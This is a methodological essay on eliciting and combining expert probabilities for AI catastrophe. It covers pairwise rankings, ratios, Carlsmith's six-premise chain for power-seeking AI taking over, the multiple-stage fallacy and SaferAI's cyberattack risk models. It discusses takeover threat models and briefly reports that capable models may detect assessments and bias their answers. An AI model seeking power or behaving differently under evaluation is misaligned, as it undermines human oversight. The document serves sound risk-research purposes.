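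One of the derivations that Hamilton and colleagues describe starts from the psychologist Duncan Luce's assumption that the relative odds of two options stay the same whatever else is on the list. This assumption fits poorly when the dangers on a list overlap. If respondents are evenly split between an AI takeover and an engineered pandemic, and the researcher then divides the pandemic into two kinds, takeover may keep half the votes while each kind of pandemic gets a quarter, making the odds of takeover against either kind 2 to 1. Asking about one pair at a time avoids splitting the vote, but respondents still need to know which scenarios each danger includes. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI helping to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks".

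Standard Bradley–Terry does not allow the answer "about equal", which is natural for risks as close as those in the table, though *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) mentions several extensions that allow ties. If every respondent picks A over every other risk, there is also no finite estimate of A's score, because a higher score always fits better.

### From scores to probabilities

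A risk that scores three times as high as another isn't necessarily three times as great. The formula gives the probability that somebody picks A, which depends on how much people agree as well as on how large they think the difference is. If everyone puts A at 1.1% and B at 1%, everyone picks A, and the estimated ratio of A's score to B's grows without limit even though the risks are nearly equal.

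Multiplying all the scores by ten would also leave every prediction unchanged. To get probabilities, a researcher has to include at least one event of known frequency as an anchor. Suppose C is a kind of natural disaster with a 0.1% chance of happening by the deadline. If probabilities are proportional to scores, A has a 0.6% chance and B a 0.2% chance.

A second anchor can test whether probability is proportional to score. Suppose another known event has a score of 3 and a probability of 0.9%. It scores three times as high as C but is nine times as likely, which suggests that probability rises with the square of the score. A's probability would then be 36 times C's, or 3.6%, six times the first estimate. A single anchor therefore can't show whether the estimate it produces is accurate. Suitable anchors are also hard to find for AI catastrophes, because an anchor event must be common enough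 for its frequency to be known, yet rare enough for respondents to disagree about whether the AI risk is greater.

### When a majority goes round in circles

Comparisons can contradict one another even if everybody who makes them is consistent. Suppose that Ana, Dan and Chloe rank three ways in which AI might cause a catastrophe:

| | Greatest risk | Middle | Smallest risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Pandemic | Takeover | War |
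| Dan | Takeover | War | Pandemic |
| Chloe | War | Pandemic | Takeover |

Ana and Chloe think a pandemic is a greater risk than a takeover, Ana and Dan put takeover above war, and Dan and Chloe put war above a pandemic. Each comparison has a two-to-one majority, but together they form a cycle of the kind the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. A committee's choice of the greatest risk would then depend on the order of the comparisons. If it first compared pandemic with takeover, and then compared the winner with war, it would name war. If it started with takeover and war, it would name a pandemic.

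If three people each chose one of the six possible orders at random, a cycle would arise in 12 of the 216 combinations, or 5.6%. Real experts share information, which should make cycles rarer, but a longer list makes them more likely.

Bradley–Terry scores can't form a cycle, so reporting only the scores can conceal a cycle in the majority votes. In the example, each danger wins three of its six comparisons, so the model gives all three the same score and predicts an even split on every pair. It would give the same scores if every majority were reversed, so researchers should publish the pairwise votes along with the scores. Average probabilities can't form a cycle either, but Chloe has not given any probabilities to average.

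### Ratios

Ratios show how much more likely one risk is than another, which rankings don't. Suppose someone says that risk A is 3 times as likely as B, B is twice as likely as C, and A is 4 times as likely as C. The first two answers imply that A is 6 times as likely as C, so the three can't all be right.

A standard remedy is to take logarithms, which turns multiplication into addition, and find the consistent ratios closest to the stated ones. If x is the logarithm of A/B and y is the logarithm of B/C, the logarithm of A/C has to be x + y. Least squares chooses x and y to make

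(x − ln 3)² + (y − ln 2)² + (x + y − ln 4)²

as small as possible. Setting the two derivatives to zero gives 2x + y = ln 12 and x + 2y = ln 8. The solution is A/B = ∛18 ≈ 2.62 and B/C ≈ 1.75, which makes A/C ≈ 4.58. Each answer has moved by the same factor, the cube root of 6/4, or about 1.14. Working with logarithms also makes "A is 3 times B" and "B is a third of A" equivalent, so the wording of the comparison doesn't affect the result.

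Unlike Bradley–Terry scores, these ratios are already about the risks themselves, so one known probability is enough to fix the rest. If C is 1% likely, B is about 1.7% likely and A 4.6%. (Repairing probabilities that contradict each other requires further rules, which a later section covers.)

Some of the best evidence on how consistently people state ratios comes from judgements of value. For *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, Nuño Sempere (2022) asked six researchers from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, to state how many times as valuable one piece of research was as another. The 15 pieces ranged from a comment on an internet forum to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory, and each researcher spent an hour or two comparing them.

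The researchers ranked the items in broadly similar orders but disagreed enormously about how much more valuable one item was than another. The most valuable item was about 10^5 times as valuable as the least valuable for one researcher, and over 10^12 times for another. Individual researchers also contradicted themselves. Misha Yagudin gave three ratios of 2, 100 and 2, which imply that one item was 400 times as valuable as another, but he said 33 when he compared those two directly. Gavin Leech's answers implied that one item was either 10 or 50,000 times as valuable as another, depending on which comparisons were used.

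Sempere combined each person's answers by choosing a reference item and taking the geometric mean of the estimates from the routes that led steadily up or down to it. In the A, B, C example, this gives √(4 × 6) ≈ 4.90 for A/C. But A/B is 2.45 if C is the reference and 3 if A is. Least squares gives the same ratios whichever item is the reference. It also gives the direct answer of 4 twice the weight of the chain that leads to 6, because the chain combines the errors of two answers.

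In *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons* (2022), the statistician Jonas Moss applied least squares to Sempere's data. He found that the typical error for five of the six researchers was between 0.86 and 1.04 on the logarithmic scale, or a factor of roughly 2.4 to 2.8. Yagudin's was 0.87. If his errors were independent, a chain of three answers would typically differ from the direct answer by a factor of 5.7, so his mismatch by a factor of 12 was not extraordinary. Leech's typical error was a factor of nine, but without four outlying answers it was about the same as everyone else's.

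Moss measured agreement between the six researchers at 0.70, where 1 is perfect, and found this impressive. But the estimates were still very uncertain. After combining everyone's answers, the 95% interval for Shannon's paper ran from 44 to 10,740 times the value of the reference article.

Moss's method works as long as some chain of comparisons connects every item to every other, so 24 risks need at least 23 ratios. Any extra ratios provide a check on consistency. The sorting procedure in Sempere's app prevented users from stating a cycle, such as A above B, B above C and C above A. Moss sees little reason to prevent this and advises people not to aim for consistency. Someone who works out a new ratio by multiplying earlier answers will look reliable without adding information.

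Sempere's next experiment was closer to AI risk. In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, Sempere (2022) asked six researchers to judge the relative value of nine sizeable AI safety grants that Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, made in 2018. They used both the pairwise app and a "tree", in which they compared each grant with a similar one and then compared those reference grants with a year of a well-known researcher's work. In many cases, the 90% intervals that one person gave for the same grant by the two methods did not overlap.

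The group then talked for an hour and made new estimates by dividing roughly 100 units of value among the grants, which some found less painful than comparing pairs. The new intervals mostly overlapped, but this is weaker evidence of agreement than it sounds, because wide intervals overlap easily and one person's interval for one grant ran from 0.1 to 1,000. Sempere took the convergence as a weak sign of accuracy and noted that social pressure could also explain it. He now favours quick relative estimates for fairly minor decisions and, for important ones, slower estimates of each step towards an outcome.

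Some participants thought that a grant might have done harm, which would make its value negative. Ratios and geometric means do not work when values can be negative. This would be a problem for comparing safeguards, since a safeguard might increase the danger, but not for comparing risks, since the probability of a catastrophe is never negative.

### Dividing up one catastrophe

Researchers can also get ratios by asking people how likely each possible cause would be if a catastrophe had happened. Ana and Dan could both give takeover a 20% share, although she puts the overall risk of takeover at 2% and he puts it at 0.2%.

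*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) put this question to 135 AI safety and governance researchers in August 2020, and 75 replied. The five named scenarios were a single hostile superintelligence, many AI systems seeking influence, AI systems pursuing easily measured goals that differ from what people want, war, and deliberate misuse. The median answer for each was between 10% and 12.5%, and for "other scenarios" it was 20%.

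Few researchers thought the five scenarios were about equally likely. Most respondents (89%) gave at most 10% to two or more scenarios, while every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. Medians also don't add up the way one person's probabilities do. The median combined probability for the three scenarios with misaligned AI was 50%, but the three separate medians sum to at most 37.5%. Respondents had little confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

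The categories caused more trouble. Clarke reports in *Lessons learned running the survey on AI existential risk* that several respondents pointed out that the scenarios overlapped. When the team tested the survey, one tester would ask for a change and the next would ask them to reverse it, particularly over whether the scenarios should be mutually exclusive. Clarke suspects that people also imagined the details of the scenarios differently, and recommends more open questions, interviews or a Delphi study, the multi-round format that the 272 experts took part in.

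The condition was also unclear. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* counted any existential catastrophe that different decisions about AI could have prevented. A reader of the LessWrong version noticed that this includes a nuclear war in a world without advanced AI, if a well-designed AI would have stopped it. The team had intended to include such cases but conceded that respondents might not have realised this. Such a war would belong under "other scenarios", because the survey's war scenario covered only wars that developments in AI had made worse. Respondents who included these cases would therefore give "other scenarios" a larger share, leaving less for the five named scenarios.

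Another reader used the shares to estimate that work on cooperation would be only half as important as work on the hardest alignment problems. The reply was that the scenarios overlap and one kind of work can reduce the risk from several of them. Better cooperation, for instance, might prevent both a war and a misaligned AI.

### Orderings that no probabilities fit

A ranking can also look consistent and still be impossible to express in probabilities. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti set out conditions for a sensible ordering of events by likelihood. As *Revealed Invariant Preference* (2024) states them, a person must be able to compare any two events, and the comparisons must not go in circles. A certain event must rank above an impossible one, and an event must rank at least as high as any narrower event it includes. Adding the same separate event to both sides of a comparison must not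 change the order. For example, if a pandemic is likelier than a war, "a pandemic or a takeover" must be likelier than "a war or a takeover", provided that only one of the three can happen.

De Finetti conjectured that every ordering which meets these conditions matches some set of probabilities. *Belief as Willingness to Bet* (2014) recounts how Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg disproved this in 1959. Their counterexample uses five outcomes, a to e, exactly one of which will happen. Somebody makes the four judgements in this table:

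| Judged more likely | Judged less likely | Starting probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| a | b or d | 6/24 each |
| c or d | a or b | 7/24 each |
| b or e | a or d | 11/24 each |
| a, b or d | c or e | 12/24 each |

The judgements meet de Finetti's conditions. Probabilities of 6/24 for a, 1/24 for b, 2/24 for c, 5/24 for d and 10/24 for e make the two sides of each row equal and produce no other ties between events that share no outcomes. The conditions all still hold if we break each tie in favour of the left-hand side, do the same wherever both sides gain the same extra outcome, and leave the rest of the order unchanged.

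But no probabilities can fit the new order. Across the four rows, each column contains a, b and d twice each and c and e once each, so the probabilities in the two columns must have the same total. If the left side were more likely in every row, the left column would have a larger total.

*Simplicial Complexes Obtained from Qualitative Probability Orders* (2011) notes that such a case needs at least five outcomes. It also needs questions about combinations, such as "b or d", because some set of probabilities always fits a ranking of single, mutually exclusive risks. Researchers who ask about combinations need the stronger test that Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg proved. The test is that no collection of strict comparisons has every outcome appearing equally often on both sides.

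An ordering that passes this test usually fits many sets of probabilities, as *On the Number of Facets of Polytopes Representing Comparative Probability Orders* (2011) points out. Suppose Chloe believes that any AI catastrophe will come from exactly one of misuse, accident or war, and ranks them in that order. Misuse could then account for just over a third of the risk, nearly all of it, or any share in between. If she adds that misuse is at least twice as likely as an accident, misuse must account for more than half of the risk.

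## Breaking one risk into a chain of conditional steps

Many people who would not put a number on an AI catastrophe are willing to say how likely each development on the way to it is. They might estimate the chance that companies build a dangerous kind of system, then the chance that somebody deploys it if it exists, then the chance that it causes a catastrophe if somebody does. Multiplying the answers gives a probability for the whole sequence:

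**P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B).**

The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability and works for any number of steps, as long as each probability is conditional on all the earlier steps having happened. Ana's 20% for the warning event and 30% for a catastrophe if that event happens form a two-step chain. Their product, 6%, is only a lower limit on her P(U), because a catastrophe could also happen without the warning event.

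### Six premises about power-seeking AI

The best-known chain comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021). Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that humanity will permanently lose power to its own AI systems by 2070. He focused on "advanced, planning, strategically aware" (APS) systems, which outperform the best humans at tasks such as research, strategy and persuasion, make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over people would do for them.

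Good Judgment, a forecasting company that grew out of Tetlock's research, later asked superforecasters to estimate the probabilities of the same premises. *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives their final medians. The table shows the probability of each premise, assuming the ones above it are true, and the "so far" columns show the running product.

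| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith | So far | Superforecasters | So far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems are possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
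| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith found the third premise the hardest to judge. He expected tests to reveal many problems before deployment unless a system was actively hiding them. He gave the fourth premise a 35% chance of being false, mainly because he expected smaller failures to come first and prompt a response. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. His note gives only the new total, so readers can't tell which premises he changed his mind about.

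Small changes to the premises' probabilities can produce a revision of that size. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five raises the result from 5% to 12%, and subtracting ten lowers it to 1.8%. Six steps at 80% each give 26%, while six at 90% give 53%. Few people can say with confidence whether an unprecedented event is 80% or 90% likely. When Carlsmith put in his own low and high guesses for every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

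### Where the reviewers disagreed

Twelve reviewers of the report gave their own probabilities. Their overall figures ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median of about 3%. The chain helps explain this spread because it shows which steps people disagree about. The lowest figure, from the philosopher David Thorstad, is more than 200,000 times smaller than Carlsmith's. Thorstad gave the third premise 0.1% and Carlsmith gave it 40%, a factor of 400. For the fifth, Thorstad gave 0.5% and Carlsmith gave 40%, a factor of 80. The other four premises together contribute a factor of only about seven.

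The superforecasters' joint probability for the first three premises was twice Carlsmith's, so they thought it more likely than he did that people would build systems of this kind and find them hard to align. But their probability for the last three premises, given the first three, was about 50 times lower than his. A debate about when such systems will arrive would therefore leave out most of their disagreement.

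Carlsmith lowered his own estimate only somewhat in response. He did not find the superforecasters' written arguments very persuasive, and he was unsure how much to trust their track record on such distant questions. He also regarded the sixth premise as largely an ethical question, where forecasting skill matters less. If the superforecasters had shared his 95% on that premise, their probabilities would have multiplied to 0.5% instead of 0.2%.

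The superforecasters' individual answers suggest another explanation for the low figure on the sixth premise. Of the 21 who first answered alone, nine gave the premise at least 95%, eight gave it 20% or less, and four were in between. Some of the low answers may come from people who think humanity could lose all power without that being a catastrophe. Others look like unconditional forecasts. One superforecaster gave 7%, 5% and 6% for the last three premises and 5% for the catastrophe overall. Those numbers are sensible as estimates of how likely each event is from today's standpoint. But if they are treated as conditional probabilities and multiplied by the same person's first three answers, the result is 0.007%, about 1/700 of the 5% overall forecast.

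### The multiple-stage objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have long argued that chains like this produce probabilities that are too low, an error Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is a 2015 article in which the election forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination. A candidate with a 50% chance at each stage has a 1.6% chance overall. *Multiple Stage Fallacy* acknowledges that a low forecast may have been reasonable in advance. Silver's more likely mistake was to assume that, even after surviving four stages, Trump would have at most a 50% chance at each of the last two. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes Yudkowsky's explanation that people struggle to update enough on a success they have only imagined.

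Multiplying the unconditional probabilities of the steps can make the estimate much too low. Suppose a catastrophe requires six safeguards to fail. A forecaster thinks institutions are equally likely to be competent, in which case each safeguard has a 20% chance of failing, or incompetent, in which case each has an 80% chance. Each safeguard's unconditional chance of failing is then 50%, and multiplying six of these gives 1.6%. But if the first safeguard fails, the institutions are probably incompetent, so the chance that the second fails rises to 68%. As each earlier safeguard fails, the chances for the remaining four are 76%, 79%, 80% and 80%. Multiplying the conditional probabilities gives 13%, about eight times the first answer.

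Yudkowsky also argues in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that people tend to give probabilities too close to the middle of the scale, so adding stages lowers their estimate of almost anything. Someone who gives 80% to each of six steps that are really 95% likely gets 26% for the whole chain instead of 74%.

Chains also leave out other routes to the same outcome. For example, developers might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity even without strong incentives, or systems that don't meet Carlsmith's definition of APS might seek power. Carlsmith therefore calls his result a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two for such cases.

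In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares objects to how the problem is divided up. He agrees that the risk is at least 5% but considers that figure much too low. His own review used three steps, at 85%, 95% and 95%, which give about 77%. He thinks that survival, not catastrophe, is the outcome that needs many things to go right. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps would then make the risk look high. For example, if survival depended on six successes, each 80% likely given the earlier ones, the chance of surviving would be 26% and the risk 74%.

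Carlsmith anticipated much of this. He replies that forecasting a catastrophe directly, or in very few steps, can hide how many things have to happen for it to occur, and that a bias in one method doesn't make another method better. He also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is a weak check, as he acknowledges, because he was already used to thinking in terms of the six premises. The unrounded results, 4.6% for three premises and 5.1% for six, are slightly incoherent. Every future that meets all six premises also meets the three, so the three-premise estimate should be at least as high.

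He then restated the premises positively, as reasons why things might turn out well. This doesn't answer Soares's objection, because the restated version still assumes that humanity is safe if any one premise fails. A real test would be to start from the conditions for a good outcome and estimate how likely it is that they all hold.

Good Judgment asked its superforecasters whether multiplying their answers gave a different result from estimating the catastrophe directly. About a dozen of the 21 reported an overall figure that closely matches their own product, probably because they calculated it, so their answers cannot show whether the chain misled them. Most of the clear mismatches go in the direction that Yudkowsky would predict. One superforecaster's premises multiply to 0.4%, but the overall figure was 15%. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the original reviewers, gave premises that multiply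 to 44% and an overall figure of 65%, though he may have counted other routes as well. The group's final overall median was 1%, compared with 0.2% from multiplying its medians, but this comparison is less useful. In the first round the mismatch went the other way, with an overall median of 0.3% and a product of 0.9%. (Pooling a chain across people raises problems of its own, which the section on combining judgements takes up, along with Froolow's "Dissolving AI Risk".)

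*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite error, in which listing many separate routes to an outcome can make the estimate of its probability too high. Ten independent routes with a 5% chance each give a total of 40%, but if the real chance of each is 1%, the total should be under 10%. Forecasters should check both a low result from a long chain and a high result from a long list of dangers by dividing the problem differently and seeing how much the answer changes.

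### From a chain to a network

A Bayesian network can represent both the hidden common cause in the safeguards example and several routes to one outcome. It is a diagram with a node for each event or condition and an arrow from each node to those that depend on it directly. If pa(xᵢ) stands for the nodes with arrows into xᵢ, known as its parents, then

**P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁|pa(x₁)) × … × P(xₙ|pa(xₙ)).**

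In an ordinary chain, every step has all the earlier steps as parents. Leaving out an arrow between two events assumes that, once we know the later event's parents, learning whether the earlier event happened would not change the later one's probability. In the safeguards example, competence has an arrow to each of the six safeguards, and no arrows run between the safeguards. The forecaster needs one probability for competence and two for each safeguard, 13 in all. Without the network, describing every combination of six failures and successes would take 63 probabilities.

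Eva's law from an earlier section also fits into a small network. Arrows run from the kind of world, hard or easy, to both the law and the catastrophe, and another arrow runs from the law to the catastrophe. The arrow from the kind of world to the law made her plain conditional forecast misleading. Imposing the law from outside amounts to deleting that arrow.

To build a network, a forecaster can start from U and keep asking "why do I think this?" about each answer, as Molly suggests in *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*. The work grows quickly because each event needs a conditional probability for every combination of its parents' outcomes. Arrows also can't form loops, so a model in which attackers and defenders react to each other has to repeat its nodes for each period. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues,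 2026) discusses both limits for a network of AI-enabled cyberattacks that Jackson and others proposed earlier that year.

### Does breaking a question down make answers more accurate?

Psychologists have mostly tested decomposition on quantities with known values. In 1975 the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong and two colleagues found that people who estimated the parts of such a quantity and then combined them were more accurate than people who guessed it directly. The advantage was greatest on questions people knew little about.

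Later results were less favourable. In 1993, Max Henrion, Gregory Fischer and Theresa Mullin asked people for whole probability distributions and found that decomposition improved neither their accuracy nor their calibration. In 1994, Donald MacGregor and Armstrong reanalysed 15 problems from two earlier studies. Decomposition had helped on the nine whose answers were extreme and uncertain, but not on the other six. In their own experiments, with 280 people, it again helped on extreme and uncertain quantities but often made other estimates worse.

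The way errors combine may explain the pattern. If someone multiplies four estimates, each typically wrong by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, some of the errors cancel and the product is typically wrong by a factor of four. Decomposition is then worthwhile if a direct guess would be wrong by more than that, as guesses about very large or unfamiliar quantities often are.

The probability of an AI catastrophe is unfamiliar, which favours decomposition, but the steps in Carlsmith's chain are nearly as unfamiliar. By contrast, a person estimating a country's petrol consumption can break it down into the number of cars and the distance each travels, and has some experience of both. Errors in estimating Carlsmith's steps are also unlikely to be independent, since a forecaster who is too optimistic about one step will probably be too optimistic about the others.

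Direct estimates have known biases as well. In an experiment that Maya Bar-Hillel published in 1973, people chose between bets on drawing marbles. Most preferred a bet that required seven successes in a row, each 90% likely, to a simple bet with a 50% chance, although the chance of seven successes is only 48%. Most also preferred the simple bet to one that required at least one success in seven tries at 10% each, which has a 52% chance. People tend to overestimate the probability of a long chain when they judge it as a whole, and to underestimate outcomes that can happen in many ways. So when a forecaster's direct estimate of catastrophe is higher than the product of the probabilities they gave the steps, the direct estimate may be the one that is wrong.

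Listing alternative routes can also mislead experts. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock described exercises in which specialists worked through many scenarios for a country's future. Their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes then added up to well over 100%. The open-minded thinkers, who were otherwise the better forecasters, inflated their probabilities the most.

### Models of AI-assisted attacks

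Engineers have used decomposition for decades. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, broke down nuclear accidents into failures of particular components and operators. AI companies now face pressure to do something similar. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on them to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods but, as Jackson and colleagues note, does not define them.

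The French non-profit SaferAI has developed one of the most detailed methods, described by Jackson and colleagues. The modellers choose a scenario, defined by an attacker, a target and a means of attack. For a baseline without AI, they use historical data to estimate how often such attacks happen, how likely each step is to succeed and how much harm results. They then show experts a language model's score on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, and ask how a model with that score would change each estimate. The cyber risk models use Cybench and BountyBench, two benchmarks that test hacking skills. The human experts take part in a multi-round Delphi study.

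In an invented example, criminal groups make 1,000 ransomware attempts a year. They have a 50% chance of getting into a network, a 40% chance of taking it over if they get in, and a 20% chance of disabling the backups if they take it over. The chance of succeeding at all three steps is 4%, so 40 attacks succeed, and at $1 million each they cost $40 million. After seeing a new AI model solve most of the benchmark tasks, experts raise the three probabilities to 60%, 60% and 40%, and the number of attempts to 1,500. The chance of success becomes 14.4%, so 216 attacks succeed and the annual cost rises to $216 million. Most of the increase comes from the chance of success, which is 3.6 times as high, while the number of attempts grows by only half.

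SaferAI fits a beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1, to the experts' estimates of each probability, instead of using single numbers like these. A computer draws one value from each curve, calculates the damage, and repeats this thousands of times. The results give a range of possible damages and show which steps contribute most to that range.

SaferAI's cyber study built nine such models, following MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. According to Jackson and colleagues, the study found that AI helped attackers across the different types of attack. In some scenarios AI made new things possible, while in others it let attackers work faster or let less skilled people take part. Knowing how AI helps in each scenario is useful for deciding which defence to strengthen, and this finding depends less on the exact numbers than the estimate of total damage does.

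### What the workshop participants worried about

Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Several members of the team work at SaferAI and others helped to propose the Bayesian network, so this is not an outside review, but the team is frank about the weaknesses of both methods.

Most current models assume that their parameters are independent, but a language model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at evading detection. Suppose experts think AI is equally likely to give attackers a 20% or an 80% chance of success at each of three steps. If a simulation draws each value separately, all three are high in one run out of eight, and the average chance of completing all three steps is 12.5%. If the values rise and fall together, all three are high in half the runs, and the average is 26%. Asking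 experts about the correlations takes a lot of work, because five parameters form ten pairs and ten parameters form 45.

Participants were also sceptical of adding detail when there is little data to support it, because a finely divided model can look more accurate than it is. Since nobody can model every scenario, many of the totals may be only lower bounds. A lower bound can help a government decide which danger to deal with first, but showing that a system is safe enough to release requires an upper bound. Most models also describe a single moment, with a fixed attack and a fixed defence, though attackers and defenders adapt, sometimes within hours.

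SaferAI's use of language models as simulated experts was more disputed. The models are cheap and available in any number, whereas few people understand both AI and, say, virology. Jackson and colleagues cite work in which simulated experts' estimates correlated highly with those of human experts or with known answers. But estimates that were always a tenth of the true value would also correlate perfectly with it. Jackson and colleagues also cite research that found that language models were biased towards subjects well represented in their training data, and that different models gave inconsistent answers. A hundred answers from one model aren't independent opinions, because the same training produced them all.

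Using language models to estimate the dangers of language models is also circular. Jackson and colleagues warn that more capable systems may detect when they are part of an assessment, which could bias their answers. They recommend combining simulated experts with human oversight and testing them much more rigorously.

Testing the models as a whole may be impossible, because the catastrophes they describe have not happened. The baseline is also becoming harder to measure, since fewer attackers work without AI. Individual steps are easier to test. For example, researchers can give only some novices access to a language model and compare how many in each group complete a hacking task. If experts had predicted that access would raise the success rate from 20% to 40%, and it rose to only 25%, the modellers could correct that estimate. Such a trial can't measure how many people would attempt a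 real attack or how quickly the victims would respond.

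## Detecting and repairing answers that contradict each other

People who are new to conditional forecasting often contradict themselves. McCaslin and colleagues report that the superforecasters and experts they surveyed often began with answers like Ben's, in which U and c together were more likely than U alone.

### What the software caught

After each question, the survey software checked that P(U) was at least P(c)P(U|c). If an answer failed this check, the software asked once for a revision. Staff then contacted anyone who finished the survey with answers that still failed.

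The software did not check the upper limit, which a small P(U) rarely reaches. At the superforecasters' average of 0.25%, P(U) could exceed the limit only if c were more than 99.75% likely. At the experts' average of about 17%, c would have to be more than 83% likely, and the highest average probability the experts gave any 2030 event was 66%. Still, a form can check both limits without asking respondents for anything more.

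A bigger gap is that the software checked only one condition at a time. Ana gave the same numbers for two warning events, c and d. Each event on its own requires P(U) to be at least 6%, so her 10% passes both tests. But if c and d cannot both happen, the two sets of catastrophes don't overlap, and P(U) must be at least 12%. The software can catch this contradiction only if the researcher tells it how the events are related.

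McCaslin and colleagues' later survey, which asked about every combination of four events, handled this better. The researchers made sure that each person's probabilities for the 16 combinations added up to 100%, and they showed respondents the P(U) their answers implied. The forms also listed respondents' earlier answers, so people could compare them with the implied figure.

The interviews had no automatic check. When the researchers calculated how much the interviewees' events would raise P(U), they left out three events from one person whose probabilities were incoherent. The remaining events would raise P(U) by a factor of 1.89 on average. The researchers could not apply the usual test without P(c), but they could have checked that no event raised P(U) more than tenfold, the most that their 10% floor on P(c) allows.

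### Why some coherent forecast always does better

Ben's answers imply a 1% probability for U and a 2% probability for "U and c". If he were willing to bet at those odds, a trader could buy a $1 bet on U from him for 1 cent and sell him a $1 bet on "U and c" for 2 cents. The trader would keep the 1-cent difference whatever happened. If U and c both happened, the two payouts would cancel, and if U didn't happen, neither bet would pay. If U happened without c, the trader would also gain a dollar.

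Ben's contradictory answers hurt his score even if nobody bets on them. De Finetti showed that when a researcher scores forecasts by their squared errors, every incoherent forecast has a coherent rival that scores better whatever happens. In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) proved this for every continuous proper scoring rule, if the researcher adds up the penalties for the separate events. They also proved the converse, that no coherent forecast has such a rival.

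The table compares Ben with a rival who gives 1.5% for both U and "U and c". Each penalty is the sum of the two squared errors, so lower is better.

| What happens | Ben (1% and 2%) | Rival (1.5% and 1.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| U does not happen | 0.00050 | 0.00045 |
| U happens with c | 1.94050 | 1.94045 |
| U happens without c | 0.98050 | 0.97045 |

The proof is easiest to see on a graph with P(U) on the horizontal axis and P(U and c) on the vertical axis. The three possible outcomes are the points (0, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 0), and the coherent forecasts fill the triangle between them. The penalty is the squared distance from the forecast to the outcome that occurs. Ben's forecast, at (0.01, 0.02), lies just outside the triangle. Moving it to the nearest point of the triangle, (0.015, 0.015), brings it closer to all three corners.

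For other proper scoring rules, Predd and colleagues replace squared distance with a Bregman divergence, and the argument still works. With the logarithmic rule, for example, the nearest coherent forecast assigns each event a probability of 1.42%, instead of the 1.5% found with squared distance. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) extends the result to rules that don't simply add up the penalties.

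The theorem guarantees only that some coherent forecast beats Ben's, and his rival gains just 0.00005 in the most likely case. Other coherent forecasts can do much worse than Ben's. Someone who gives both events 50% is coherent, but will have a penalty of 0.5 if U doesn't happen, a thousand times Ben's. Ben therefore has a good reason to revise his answers, but we don't yet have a reason to trust a stranger's forecast over his just because it is coherent.

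### The nearest coherent answers

Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi turned the same geometry into a method of repair, the coherent approximation principle. It replaces the stated probabilities, written p̂ᵢ, with the coherent probabilities pᵢ that make

**Σ (pᵢ − p̂ᵢ)²**

as small as possible. As Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues explain in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, this amounts to treating each answer as a coherent belief plus a random error, with errors of the same typical size for every question. The method can also combine a whole panel's answers, even if some people skip questions.

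The repair is easy for Ben but can be very hard for a long survey. A general solution needs a probability for every combination of events, and 30 yes/no events have over a billion combinations. Even checking whether a set of answers is coherent is "NP-hard", which means nobody knows a method that stays fast for every large set. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues therefore repair small groups of related answers in turn, such as two events and their conjunction, and go through the groups repeatedly. Their program handled 1,598 distinct events in about ten seconds, where Osherson and Vardi's had taken hours. No pass can worsen the squared-error score, whichever events occur. But the final answers may still contradict each other across groups, as Ana's do when c and d exclude each other.

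Conditional forecasts can also make the nearest coherent set of answers harder to find. When every answer is the probability of an event, any point halfway between two coherent sets is also coherent, which guarantees a single nearest set. This isn't true when some answers are conditional probabilities. A forecaster could coherently say that c is 90% likely, that U is 10% likely if c happens, and that U is 9% likely overall. They could also coherently say 10%, 90% and 9%. But the halfway point, 50%, 50% and 9%, is impossible because P(U) would have to be at least 25%. (Averaging different people's answers can fail in the same way, as a later section describes.) The problem arises because P(c) is multiplied by P(U|c) and the repair may change both. There may then be several equally near repairs, and a program that improves its answer step by step can get stuck on one that isn't the nearest.

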